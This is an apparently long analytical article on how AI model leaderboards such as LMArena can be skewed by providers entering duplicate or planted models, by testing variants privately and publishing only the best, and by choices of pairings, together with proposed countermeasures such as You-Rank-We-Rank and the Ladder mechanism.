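LMArena reported in July 2025 that it had strengthened its filters for repeated prompts and for conversations that reveal a model's identity. But by April 2026 Arena had dropped the list of safeguards from its policy. The current version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also omits the list and doesn't mention login. Keeping the details of fraud detection secret makes sense, since they would help manipulators avoid it. Arena seems to have less reason to withhold whether people must log in before their votes count.

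Arena has also reduced the amount of data it promises to share. In May 2025, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July onwards, including which models took part, so that others could reproduce the ranking. In the April 2026 version of its policy and the current one, it promises only "a fraction of the data", although it still writes that "anyone can audit our leaderboard" with the public data.

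Besides the complete votes, an auditor looking for fraud would need to know which votes came from the same user, when that user cast them and which votes Arena had discarded. Arena could replace users' identities with random codes and publish the records after a delay. Outsiders could then run a likelihood test themselves, though they still couldn't tell whether two codes belonged to the same person.

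## Copies and planted entries

A provider can raise its place in the ranking without casting any votes, because it decides which models to enter. It can enter the same model several times, or enter a model to change other models' scores. Either can work even if every vote is honest, so identity checks that stop one person from voting under many names don't prevent it.

### Independence of clones

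In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, Tideman (1987) explains how he became treasurer of his school class at age 12. He was running against Michelle, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He got 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11. If Charlotte's voters all had Michelle as their second choice, Michelle would have beaten him 23 to 13 in a two-way race.

Tideman calls a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them or tied with any of them. A rule is independent of clones if removing a clone from the ballot never changes whether the winner comes from the group or whether a particular outsider wins.

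The rule in the school election, under which the candidate with the most first choices wins, fails this test because similar candidates split their supporters' votes. The Borda count fails it in the opposite direction, because a candidate gains on its rivals when the ballot includes a copy of it that every voter ranks immediately below it. Arena's ranking is close to a Borda count, so copies on an arena are more likely to help a model than to hurt it.

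Some rules are independent of clones. The single transferable vote, for example, would have eliminated Charlotte and transferred her votes to Michelle. Tideman also designed ranked pairs, which accepts the largest head-to-head majorities first and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. It is independent of clones except in some cases involving ties, and Zavist and Tideman (1989) removed those exceptions with a tie-breaking rule in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*.

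Copies can affect an arena's ranking for two reasons. Each copy's score depends partly on luck because the copy collects its own limited sample of votes. Voters also differ in taste, so an added model can change the order of the others even with unlimited votes.

### An extra draw

Hays and colleagues isolate the effect of luck by assuming that every voter follows the same Bradley-Terry formula and every pair of models has the same number of votes. Under these assumptions, the ranking would be correct with unlimited votes, and submitting copies would not help. With limited votes, each fitted score is the model's true strength plus a random error, so the provider benefits from whichever copy's error raises its score the most. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect.

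Submitting several copies of a model raises its best score less when each copy has more votes. If each copy has 10,000 battles against opponents of similar strength, its score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The better of two copies then scores about 2 points above the model's true strength on average, and the best of five about 4 points above. With 1,000 battles per copy, these figures rise to about 6 and 13 points. Near the top of Arena's list, where neighbours are about three points apart, a gain of 6 points moves a model up about two places, and 13 points about four.

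A copy also has a second effect, because it is a new competitor that every other model has to face. A strong copy takes wins from the provider's rivals but also from the provider's own models, so this effect can help or hurt. Hays and colleagues prove that it is small in a large arena. The most it can change any existing model's chance of finishing first is

C/√m + C_m/√s

where m is the number of models, s is the number of votes per pair, C is a constant and C_m depends only on m. Four times as many votes per pair would halve the second term but leave the first unchanged, so the bound is only useful if there are also many models.

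Their main theorem shows when the extra draw outweighs any harm from the new competitor. A model is competitive if, on leaderboards that matter to its provider, it has a real chance of finishing first and there is also a real chance that none of the provider's models does. Given fixed minimums for these chances and for the importance of the leaderboards, entering one more copy of a competitive model raises the provider's expected payoff in any arena with enough models and enough votes per pair. This holds whatever other providers do, and however many copies the provider already has, as long as the model is still competitive.

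The theorem requires many votes, which reduce the role of luck but also settle more contests. Once there are enough votes to show that a model is clearly second best, it stops being competitive and copying it is no longer worthwhile. Two nearly equal leaders remain competitive for much longer.

The gain can be large. If n providers each enter one equally good model, each has a 1/n chance of finishing first. A provider that enters k copies instead of one raises its chance to

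k / (k + n − 1)

With ten providers, one of which enters five copies, that is 36% instead of 10%. If the other nine also enter five copies each, everyone is back at 10%. But the arena now has 1,225 pairs of models instead of 45, so the same number of votes gives each pair about one twenty-seventh as many. The scores become noisier, so luck matters more.

#### Simulated copies on Arena's leaderboards

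Hays and colleagues estimated the effect in practice from a snapshot of Arena's largest leaderboards taken on January 1, 2026. They treated the published scores as the models' true strengths and simulated votes for every pair of models, using each leaderboard's average number of votes per pair. They then added one to five copies of one model at a time and recorded the best rank any of its copies reached.

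On the Expert, Multiturn and Coding leaderboards, which have fewer than 30 votes per pair, a single copy raised some models by around eight places on average. Gains were much smaller on the Text leaderboard, which has more votes per pair. Additional copies raised a model further, with slightly diminishing returns.

The models that gained the most places had many close rivals, so a few extra points moved them past several others. The very best models gained almost no places, partly because a model that never falls below third can climb at most two. Copying could still benefit their providers, since moving from second to first may be worth more to them than gaining eight places further down the ranking.

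The simulations probably understate the effect a little. Published scores already contain some luck, which tends to spread them further apart than the models' true strengths. The real models are therefore probably closer in strength than the simulated ones, so a lucky score would move a model up more places.

Hays and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to the live site, and one ranked several places above the other. The copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so anyone who checked them could have seen that the difference might be due to chance. Hays and colleagues analyze copies that all appear on the public list, but a provider can also get extra chances at a high score by testing unreleased variants in private.

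### When voters disagree

Unlimited votes would give every copy the same score, but an added model could still change the order of the others. Suppose 45 voters rank three models A, C, B, and another 55 rank them B, A, C. B is the Condorcet winner, since it beats A and C by 55 to 45 each. A and C are clones in Tideman's sense, because nobody ranks B between them. With one point for every model ranked below, the Borda count gives:

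| Model | Points with C | Points without C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 145 | 45 |
| B | 110 | 55 |
| C | 45 | – |

A's provider can therefore take first place by entering C, a slightly worse version of A. A's 45 supporters now rank C between A and B, which puts A two steps above B instead of one. The other 55 rank C below both, so they still put B one step above A.

Bradley-Terry scores show the same reversal. With 100 votes on each pair, B leads A by 35 points without C. Adding C puts A 92 points ahead of B, although no voter has changed their mind about A and B.

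More versions make the problem worse. If A's provider enters k versions and every voter ranks them all directly below A, then A beats B as long as more than 1/(k + 2) of the voters prefer A to B. With one version, A needs just over a third of the voters, and with ten it needs just over a twelfth.

None of this could happen if a single Bradley-Terry formula described all the voters and there were enough votes. A and C do equally well against B, so the formula would give them equal strengths and predict that they split their battles against each other evenly, but in the example A wins all of those battles.

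C is a worse version of A, but an exact copy can also change which model comes first. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, study Bradley-Terry scores as a way of training language models on human preferences. They call a method robust if adding a near-duplicate hardly changes any score, assuming the recorded win rates match the true ones. The standard way of fitting the scores is not robust, even with chance errors in the win rates ruled out.

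Their example has three models, here called D, E and F, and three groups of voters. The first group, 40% of the total, prefers D to E and E to F. The second, 30%, prefers F to D and D to E. The third, also 30%, prefers E to F and F to D. Individual votes are slightly random, so a voter picks the better of two neighbours in their order ten times out of eleven. With 100 votes on each pair, the wins are:

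| Model | Against D | Against E | Against F | Total | Total with a copy of F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | – | 64 | 45 | 109 | 154 |
| E | 36 | – | 64 | 100 | 164 |
| F | 55 | 36 | – | 91 | 141 |

D leads at first. Adding a copy of F gives D another opponent it usually loses to and gives E another it usually beats, so E takes the lead. F stays behind both, so its provider gains nothing in rank. E's provider benefits, so it would have a reason to plant the copy.

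Arena's voters differ enough for this to matter. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 votes on 52 models in 116 languages, and fitted separate rankings for different language families. The top five models overall were, on average, 5 to 14 places away from their overall rank in these separate rankings. One of the five, Grok-4, came last in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages. Some of these shifts must be noise, since some language groups have few votes. But Moondra and colleagues found that scores were much more spread out within language groups than within random groups of votes.

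### Planted entries in Arena's data

Fleisig and colleagues, who call this kind of manipulation strategic nomination, tested it on the same set of Arena votes on 55 models. For each target model, they looked for the model that would help it most if copied. They then added as many as ten copies of that model, along with its battles, and recalculated the ranking.

The target rose by 2.7 places on average. Most gains were between one and seven places, but the largest was 15, in one case from 19th to fourth. As with false votes, targets just below a cluster of close rivals were easier to move. Targets whose win rates varied a lot between opponents were also easier to move.

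The best model to plant is one that the target beats more easily than its rivals do, because each copy then adds more to the target's average win rate than to theirs. Finding it takes little computing, since the manipulator only has to try each candidate once. The manipulator doesn't need false votes or a way to identify anonymous models, and the planted model doesn't have to lose on purpose.

These gains may not carry over to the live leaderboard, where ten copies would join about 300 models instead of 55 and so make up a much smaller share of the field. A target three points behind a rival has an average win rate about 0.43 percentage points lower. To catch up with the help of ten planted copies in a field of 55, it has to beat the copies about 2 percentage points more often than the rival does. In a field of 300, it has to beat them about 13 percentage points more often.

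The simulated copies may also exaggerate the effect because they repeat the planted model's past battles, whereas real copies would collect new votes. The data contain only about 67 votes per pair, so the win rate between two models has a standard error of about six percentage points. If the target happened to do well against a model, all ten copies of that model would repeat the luck. Searching for the model whose copies help the target most is also more likely to pick one with lucky results.

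However, luck probably doesn't explain most of the gains. If it did, the gains should have been larger in smaller sets of votes, but in their tests with sets of different sizes, the largest gain rose slightly as the set grew. More votes therefore reduce the value of an extra draw, but they don't seem to protect a leaderboard against planted entries.

Models that nobody planted can also shift each other's ranks. Fleisig and colleagues found that 42% of models ranked at least one place higher because one other model was on the leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the most battles, raised six models by one to three places. Model families also affected the ranks of their own members. Other Claude models raised Claude 3 Sonnet by two places, and other Gemma models did the same for one version of Gemma 2.

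Proving that a provider had planted a model would be hard, because providers also have good reasons to enter similar models. In October 2026, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* listed claude-opus-5.5-high and claude-opus-5.5-max as separate entries. The names suggest two settings of the same model, and users may well want to know which gives better answers.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest preventing providers from submitting many similar models at once, or changing the scoring so that results among low-ranked models count for less. To enforce a limit, the operator would have to decide which models are too similar. Hays and colleagues point out that the operator may not be able to see a model's internals, and that a provider could alter each copy slightly to avoid detection.

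### You-Rank-We-Rank

Hays and colleagues propose a rule, You-Rank-We-Rank, that works without detecting copies:

1. Each provider submits a list of its own models in order, with the best first.
2. The operator fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes as usual.
3. The operator caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models that its provider listed above it.
4. The operator ranks all models by the resulting scores. If two models from one provider are tied, the provider's order decides.

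Suppose a provider enters two copies of a model, and by chance one scores 1480 and the other 1495. The provider had to choose their order without knowing which would do better, so two cases are equally likely:

| First-listed copy | Second-listed copy | Best score now | Best score under You-Rank-We-Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1480 | 1495 | 1495 | 1480 |
| 1495 | 1480 | 1495 | 1495 |

In the first case, the rule lowers the second copy to 1480. The provider's best score is therefore always the score of the copy it listed first. This score averages 1487.5 over the two cases, the same as a single entry with these two possible scores would average. Under the current rule, the provider would get 1495 in both cases.

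Using the lowest score instead of an average is important. Su and colleagues designed a similar system for academic peer review, in which authors rank their own papers and the system in effect averages scores that contradict the authors' order. With averaging, both copies would get 1487.5 in the first case, and in the second, the better copy would keep its 1495. The provider's best score would average 1491.25 across the two cases, so copying would still benefit the provider.

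Under You-Rank-We-Rank, a copy can still affect other models' scores by competing against them, so the guarantee is only approximate. With enough models and enough votes per pair, a provider can gain at most a tiny amount by doing anything other than entering each of its distinct models once, whatever order it submits. In simulations based on Arena's leaderboards, the average gain from copying was close to zero even with five copies. Some models still rose by up to about two places, mostly in the middle of leaderboards with few votes per pair.

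The guarantee assumes that all voters follow the same Bradley-Terry formula, so it doesn't cover planted entries that exploit differences in taste. In the example with 45 and 55 voters, A's provider would list A above C. A already scores higher than C, so the cap changes nothing and A still finishes ahead of B.

#### What the lists add to accuracy

You-Rank-We-Rank can also make the ranking more accurate, because the providers' lists may add information that the votes don't contain. If every provider lists its models in the correct order, the rule can't increase the largest error in the scores. Suppose every fitted score is within 10 points of the model's true strength. The rule gives each model the lowest fitted score among itself and the models listed above it. In a correct list, the model's true strength is also the lowest in that group. Since every fitted score in the group is off by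 at most 10 points, the lowest one is within 10 points of the model's true strength.

In the simulations with correct lists, You-Rank-We-Rank came closer to the true ranking on all six leaderboards, and its advantage grew with the number of copies. Hays and colleagues measured closeness by counting the pairs of models ranked in the wrong order, and You-Rank-We-Rank often had dozens fewer.

They then added errors to the providers' lists, which put between 30 and 400 pairs in the wrong order among about 300 models. The rule was still more accurate at most error levels, and lost its advantage only when there were roughly as many misordered pairs as models. A provider that doesn't know which of its models is better could find out through private testing, which takes relatively few votes to compare a few models. But the public score must then come from new votes, or the luck from the private test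 would carry over.

#### Reasons to submit a false list

Providers may also have a reason to list their models in the wrong order. Suppose a provider has a closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight one. Neither can lead the overall ranking, but the weaker one could lead the ranking of open-weight models, where its closest rival scores 1446. By chance, the closed model scores 1440 and the open-weight one 1452. If the provider honestly lists the closed model first, the cap lowers the open-weight model's score to 1440, and it loses first place to the rival. If the provider had listed the open-weight model first, both models would have kept their scores.

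The provider can thus protect its open-weight model with a false list, but the closed model can then no longer score higher than the open-weight one. The provider may not care, but readers would see the closed model ranked too low, and more votes wouldn't correct the error.

The incentive disappears if the better model is so far ahead that bad luck couldn't bring its score below the other's. With enough votes, honesty is therefore close to the best strategy for everyone. Hays and colleagues concede that the rule is also least needed then, since copying brings little benefit with that many votes.

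One variant applies the cap only between models whose confidence intervals overlap. With enough votes, the intervals separate and the operator ignores the provider's order, so the final ranking is correct even if that order was false. This slightly weakens the guarantee against copying, because two copies' intervals could fail to overlap by chance.

The intervals have to be wide to keep that risk low for every pair at once. With 300 models and a total risk of 5%, they would be about two and a half times as wide as ordinary 95% intervals. For models with 10,000 battles each, the cap would still apply between two models less than about 34 points apart. That gap covers more than ten places near the top of Arena's ranking, so a false list could do a lot of damage before there were enough votes to override it.

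Another variant applies the cap separately on each leaderboard. The closed model doesn't appear on the open-weight leaderboard, so it can't lower the other model's score there. If providers enter each model only once, an honest list is then the best strategy with any number of votes. However, the operator has to define and publish each leaderboard separately, and the results may conflict. In the example, the open-weight model would beat its rival 1452 to 1446 on the open-weight leaderboard but lose to it 1440 to 1446 on the overall one. Hays and colleagues acknowledge that users might find this confusing.

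#### Copies entered one after another

The guarantees assume that providers enter all their models and submit their lists before any votes come in. But on a live arena, new models arrive all the time. A provider could enter one copy, wait for its score, and then enter another at the top of its list. The earlier copies would then be below the new one, so they couldn't lower its score. The provider could repeat this until a copy got a high score by chance.

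A provider wouldn't need to submit many copies. If each copy has 1,000 battles, about one in six will score at least 11 points above the model's true strength, enough to gain almost four places near the top. This advantage would shrink as more votes came in, but the provider could already have announced its result. The operator could require new entries to rank below existing ones, but then a provider's improved models could never outrank its old ones. Hays and colleagues leave the problem for future work.

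## Private testing and selective publication

A provider can test many unreleased variants of a model under codenames, release the one with the highest score and withdraw the rest before outsiders learn how they did. When a provider instead enters several copies of a model publicly, anyone can see all their scores.

### The best of many noisy scores

As with public copies, the highest of several scores probably belongs to a variant whose random error was in its favour. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of private testing on Chatbot Arena, includes a short proof that the highest of several independent scores is higher on average than a single score. Let F(x) be the chance that one score is at most x. If N scores are independent, the chance that all of them are at most x is F(x)^N. For two or more scores, this is smaller than F(x) unless F(x) is 0 or 1. The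 highest score is therefore more likely than a single score to exceed x, so its average is higher.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected gain is a fixed multiple of the standard error. On Arena's scale, the standard error is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, provided the opponents are about equally strong. That is 6.3 points for 3,000 votes and 11 points for 1,000. For identical variants, the best score exceeds the true strength by this much on average:

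| Variants tested | Gain in standard errors | Points, 3,000 votes each | Points, 1,000 votes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 | 25 |

The first few variants add the most. In practice, though, variants usually aren't identical. A provider may have trained them on different data or with different settings, so the one with the highest score may really be better. Suppose the true strengths also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation s, and the standard error of each score is e. The top score then exceeds the average variant's strength by

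(gain in standard errors, from the table) × √(s² + e²)

On average, a share s² / (s² + e²) of this gain is real and the rest is luck. For 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, that gives:

| Standard deviation of true strengths | Total gain | Real difference | Luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 20 | 42 | 38 | 4 |

The more the variants differ, the more a provider gains from testing them, and the smaller the share of that gain that comes from luck. Much of the dispute between Singh and colleagues and LMArena is about whether the rest of the gain, which comes from real differences between variants, should count as a distortion.

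### Counting private variants

From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues used a script to start about 150 battles a day on Chatbot Arena and ask the models who had trained them. LMArena discards such conversations, so this shouldn't have affected the ranking. On the main leaderboard, they found 27 unreleased models whose answers named Meta as their maker, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. They also found ten from Google and seven from Amazon, but none from academic laboratories. A smaller search of the vision leaderboard, which tests models on images, found 16 more from Meta, bringing Meta's total to 43.

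These counts are approximate. Four of the 27 attributions to Meta rest on only one or two answers, and a model's answer about its origin can be wrong. Some of LMArena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. On the other hand, a small daily sample could easily have missed some variants, and the researchers couldn't attribute 14 models to anyone. The paper places all 27 Meta variants in March, although its records show two of them in battles in February.

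Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere's models compete on the same leaderboard. They disclose this and explain that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in relatively few battles. Their ties to Cohere are a reason to check their interpretation carefully, but LMArena did not dispute the count of 27 in its published reply.

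### Two experiments on the live site

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues ran the experiment with identical copies mentioned earlier, using Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B. They didn't tell LMArena that the two entries were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them.

The 95% intervals extended about 21 points either way, so the standard error was about 11 points. With errors that large, the scores of two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, and by 17 or more in over a quarter of cases. Chance could therefore easily produce this result. A provider that always published the better of two such scores would gain about six points on average without improving its model.

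The researchers also submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Both had been candidates for release, and each was slightly better than the other on some internal tests. They scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models ranked between them. Given the scores' confidence intervals, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably liked one version more than the other. However, Singh and colleagues describe these scores as the extremes of what the two versions obtained, so the typical gap may have been smaller.

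#### The disputed simulation

The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation. The Decoder reported that a model could gain about 100 points with ten entries. The paper's summary of its findings gives the same figure, but its main text and appendix put the gain at about 50 points from 20 variants. The final conference version doesn't seem to resolve the discrepancy. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* on the website of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, gives no figure for the simulated gain, and neither do the slides that Singh and colleagues prepared for the conference.

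The two figures imply very different amounts of variation among the variants' scores. The best of 20 normal draws is, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points requires a standard deviation of about 27. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires one of 65, which is hard to believe for versions of one model, since only about 56 points separate first and twentieth place on Arena. A standard deviation of 27 is more plausible but still large, and nobody outside Meta knows how much its variants differed.

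### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. A different version, which Meta had tuned for conversation, took second place on Chatbot Arena under almost the same name, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. Users who tried the released model were puzzled that it seemed worse than models ranked below the tuned version.

On April 8, LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the entry "to optimize for human preference", and that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the statement on his blog. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the released version to the arena. The Decoder reported that Meta acknowledged optimising the listed version for the benchmark, and that the released version did significantly worse.

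The experimental version may well have deserved second place by the arena's own standard, since voters did prefer its answers. The ranking misled people because they couldn't download the model that had earned it. More votes would have made the score more precise without fixing that problem. It isn't public whether the experimental version scored highest of the 27 variants, so the case doesn't show how much Meta gained by choosing among them.

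A rule against this kind of substitution would require the listed model to be exactly the one the public can use. LMArena's May 2025 policy limits the leaderboard to publicly available models. It also requires companies that host someone else's model to keep the version fixed while it is listed, but has no equally explicit rule for developers that host their own models.

### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the accusation of favouritism and the size of the gain. It says that any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that large laboratories test more because they develop more models. LMArena had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. It had also helped Cohere test nine such models since January 2025, two to three times as many as it tested for OpenAI or xAI.

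Singh and colleagues maintain that only some providers knew they could test many variants at once. They write that Cohere learned this only after asking LMArena why its model appeared so rarely. In its reply, LMArena promised to "explicitly state" in a future policy that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier rules hadn't made this clear. Such unequal knowledge can favour some providers even if the operator never intended it.

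LMArena makes a strong statistical case about the size of the gain. *Feedback on Figure 7*, its technical note, points out that the disputed simulation's result depends almost entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. LMArena ran its own simulation with identical variants, based on real arena data, and found a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Even this gain shrinks towards zero as new users vote on the published model. Any lasting advantage must come from a model that voters really prefer, and LMArena argues that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job".

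LMArena also objected that the researchers had left out the confidence intervals for the two identical copies. The revised paper includes these intervals, which overlap. The overlap matters less than it seems, because readers can't see it if a provider publishes one score and withdraws the other.

LMArena also said the paper understated the share of battles that went to open models, reporting 8.8% when the correct figure was 40.9%. The revised paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with open weights but more restrictive licences. These add up to 38.6%, so most of the disagreement was about which models count as open.

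### What fresh votes can remove

In an appendix, Singh and colleagues analyze identical and different variants separately. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, their approximation gives a gain of 17.7 points. The exact expected value under their assumptions is about 14, and LMArena found 11. The two sides nearly agree on the size of the gain from luck, and both say it vanishes with enough votes. Singh and colleagues argue that when the variants differ, part of the gain remains no matter how many votes come in.

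A selected variant's inflated score falls faster if the operator discards the votes from private testing. Suppose the highest-scoring of 27 identical variants received 3,000 votes in private testing and starts out 13 points too high. If those votes still count after release, 2,000 new votes reduce the excess only to about 8 points, and it takes almost 10,000 to bring it below three points, the typical gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. If the operator discards the test votes, the excess disappears at once, because the errors in the new votes are independent of the provider's choice of variant.

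LMArena used to list a tested model once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the beginning of testing. A provider could therefore announce the model's rank when luck affected it most. Under the May 2025 policy, a score is labeled "provisional" until the model has received 2,000 votes after release, but only if more than ten variants were in testing at the same time. With ten variants, the label doesn't apply, although the expected gain from luck is about 10 points. A provider could also avoid the label by testing ten variants, withdrawing them and testing another ten.

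Fresh votes cannot correct for selection in favour of whatever voters like. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, notes that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to do well, although neither necessarily makes an answer more useful. Suppose 27 variants differ slightly in usefulness, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and more in how appealing their style is, with a standard deviation of 15. If the two are unrelated and each variant has 3,000 votes, the expected gain from picking the top scorer is about 34 points:

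| Source of the gain | Points | Do fresh votes remove it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More useful answers | 3 | No |
| More appealing style | 26 | No |
| Luck | 5 | Yes |

If the score is meant to measure what voters prefer, LMArena would be right that this model deserves it. But a reader who takes it to mean the model is more capable would be mostly wrong, and more votes would only reinforce the mistake. Arena's style correction, where it applies, should reduce this effect, but only for the features it measures.

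Unequal testing also makes the leaderboard a poor guide to which provider builds better models. In one of the paper's simulations, a provider with a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger rival by publishing the best of several variants, while the rival submits only one. The top-ranked model may still be the better of the two published, but its rank doesn't show that its provider's models are better in general.

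### Disclosure, limits and a fresh start

Singh and colleagues want LMArena to permanently publish the scores of all private variants. Cohere's summary of their study, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), also recommends a public limit on how many variants each provider may test at once, such as three. If a provider tested three identical variants with 3,000 votes each, luck would add about 5 points to the best variant's score, compared with 13 for 27 variants. But if the limit applies only to simultaneous tests, a provider can get around it by testing more variants later.

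Publication would let readers see how many variants a provider had tested and whether the winner stood out. Willison asks for a footnote with this information on each top score. From the number of variants and the number of votes, a reader could at least estimate how many points might be due to luck. Luck would still affect the scores, and a provider could still advertise its best variant, as it can when it enters copies in public.

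In its first response, which disappointed him, LMArena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a provider releases. That rule prevents a provider from advertising the score of a model nobody can use, but the provider can still compare private scores to choose which model to release.

LMArena adopted only part of these proposals. Its May 2025 policy states that every provider may test multiple variants, introduces the provisional label, and announces a public list of retired models. Private results still go only to the provider, along with up to 20% of the votes. The policy sets no fixed limit on the number of variants, and providers may withdraw one before its rating has settled. In August 2026, Arena's renamed website still carried the 2025 reply, including the claim that selection bias quickly disappears.

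Separating testing from scoring matters more under Arena's newer policy, which lists models from 1,000 votes. If a provider chooses among 27 identical variants after 1,000 votes each, the winner's initial score is about 22 points too high. Arena could remove that excess by publishing a score based only on votes cast after the provider has committed to a model. This would leave the earlier votes out of the score and delay the result, but nobody would have to reveal failed experiments.

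### The Ladder mechanism

This problem is worse on leaderboards that use a fixed set of test questions, because there are no new votes to correct the result. Kaggle's machine learning competitions work this way. Participants receive test examples without the correct labels and submit their guesses. The score they see is based on some of the hidden labels, so each score reveals a little about those labels.

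Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that exploits this without any machine learning. Suppose each label is either 0 or 1:

1. Submit many lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that got at least half the labels right.
3. For each example, submit the label that most of these lists chose.

With 4,000 hidden labels, each list that the attacker keeps is right about 50.6% of the time on average. A majority vote among 500 such lists raises accuracy on the leaderboard to about 61%, and collecting them takes roughly 1,000 random submissions. On new examples, the majority vote would still be wrong half the time.

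This attack is much more powerful than picking the best submission. With k submissions and n labels, its gain grows in proportion to √(k/n), so four times as many submissions double it. The gain from picking the best random list grows only in proportion to √(log k / n).

Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism limits what participants can learn by withholding small improvements. The organiser chooses a step size η and proceeds as follows:

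1. Compute the error of the new submission on the hidden labels.
2. If it is more than η below the participant's best published error, publish the new error, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, show the old best error again.

Suppose the step is one percentage point and a participant's best published error is 30%. If the next submission has an error of 29.6%, the leaderboard still shows 30%, and the participant doesn't learn that the submission was slightly better. An error of 28.7% would be a large enough improvement to update the score, which would be rounded to 29%. Most random submissions therefore return the same number as before, which gives the attacker almost no information to combine.

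#### What the Ladder guarantees

The guarantee covers participants who choose each submission in light of all earlier feedback. It concerns the gap between the published best error and the lowest true error among all submissions so far. For a suitable step size, this gap is very likely to be at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The proof counts the possible histories. A participant's next submission can depend only on the feedback so far, and the published error can fall by a full step of η only about 1/η times before it reaches zero. The timing of those few improvements and what the leaderboard showed each time therefore determine the entire history, which limits how many different submissions could arise. For each of them, a standard bound gives the chance that its error on the hidden labels is far from its true error. Adding up these chances bounds the probability that this happens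 for any submission, whatever strategy the participant uses.

The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm, so a participant gains little by making many more of them. But the guarantee is weak for small test sets. With 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, the exact formula guarantees only that the published error is within about 22 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence. Blum and Hardt also prove that, for k submissions and n labels, no method can guarantee a gap smaller than on the order of √(log k / n). This limit is lower than the current guarantee, so a better rule or a better proof may be possible.

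In practice the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own step size by requiring an improvement of at least one standard error over the previous best. They simulated the attack with 4,000 hidden labels and adapted it to work better against the Ladder. Kaggle's usual method gave a strongly inflated result, while the Ladder's result stayed within the range expected from chance. Blum and Hardt also recalculated the rankings of a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams. Only a few places in the top ten changed, and the differences were not statistically significant, so the protection had very little effect on honest participants.

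A participant with several accounts can weaken this protection, because the organiser normally keeps a separate best score for each team. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of labels sufficient for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Someone with ten accounts could force the organiser to collect about ten times as many labels. Blum and Hardt suggest a more cautious version that applies the rule to each rank on the leaderboard instead of each team, so that extra accounts don't help.

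An arena could use a similar rule in private testing and report a variant's score only if it clearly beat the provider's previous best. Providers would then learn less from small changes, and a variant would need more than a little luck to replace an earlier one. But the Ladder protects only against measurement error, so a variant that voters clearly preferred for its style would still pass.

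## How pairings, prompts and retirements shift the ranking

Even if every vote is honest and every provider enters a single model, the ranking depends on which models the operator pairs, what users ask them, and how long the operator keeps each model in the arena.

### Choosing which models meet

The simplest method is uniform sampling, which gives every pair the same chance. It spends many votes on pairs whose result is already clear. *Chatbot Arena* proposes active sampling instead, which favours pairs where one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most. The chance of drawing a pair is proportional to

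√(v / n) − √(v / (n + 1))

where n is the number of votes on that pair so far and v is the estimated variance of its result. The first term is the current standard error and the second is the standard error after one more vote. If two pairs have the same variance but one has 10 votes and the other 100, the rule draws the less tested pair about 30 times as often.

The operators tested this in a simulation based on 213,576 real votes. Estimating the win rates of all pairs to a given precision took 6,800 votes with random sampling and 4,400 with active sampling. Estimating the Bradley-Terry scores took 17,200 votes with random sampling and 16,400 with active sampling, only about 5% fewer.

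Arena's weights correct for uneven pairing by making each vote count for less when it comes from a pair of models that is drawn often. Without these weights, an operator could change a model's score by choosing which opponents it faces. Suppose a model wins 55% of its battles against one group of models and 45% against another, equally strong group. Its score would match theirs if it met both groups equally often, but would be about 35 points higher if it met only the first group.

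The weights correct this only if every pair of models keeps some chance of being matched. Retiring a model reduces that chance to zero for every pair that includes it, and the weights cannot make up for the missing votes.

### Why retirement can reverse an order

Singh and colleagues cite a 1957 result by Ford on when the Bradley-Terry fit has a single, finite solution. Each group must have at least one win against the other, no matter how the models are split into two groups. If the two groups never play each other, adding 100 points to every model in one of them would not change the prediction for any recorded battle. If one group wins every battle between them, the best fit puts it infinitely far ahead.

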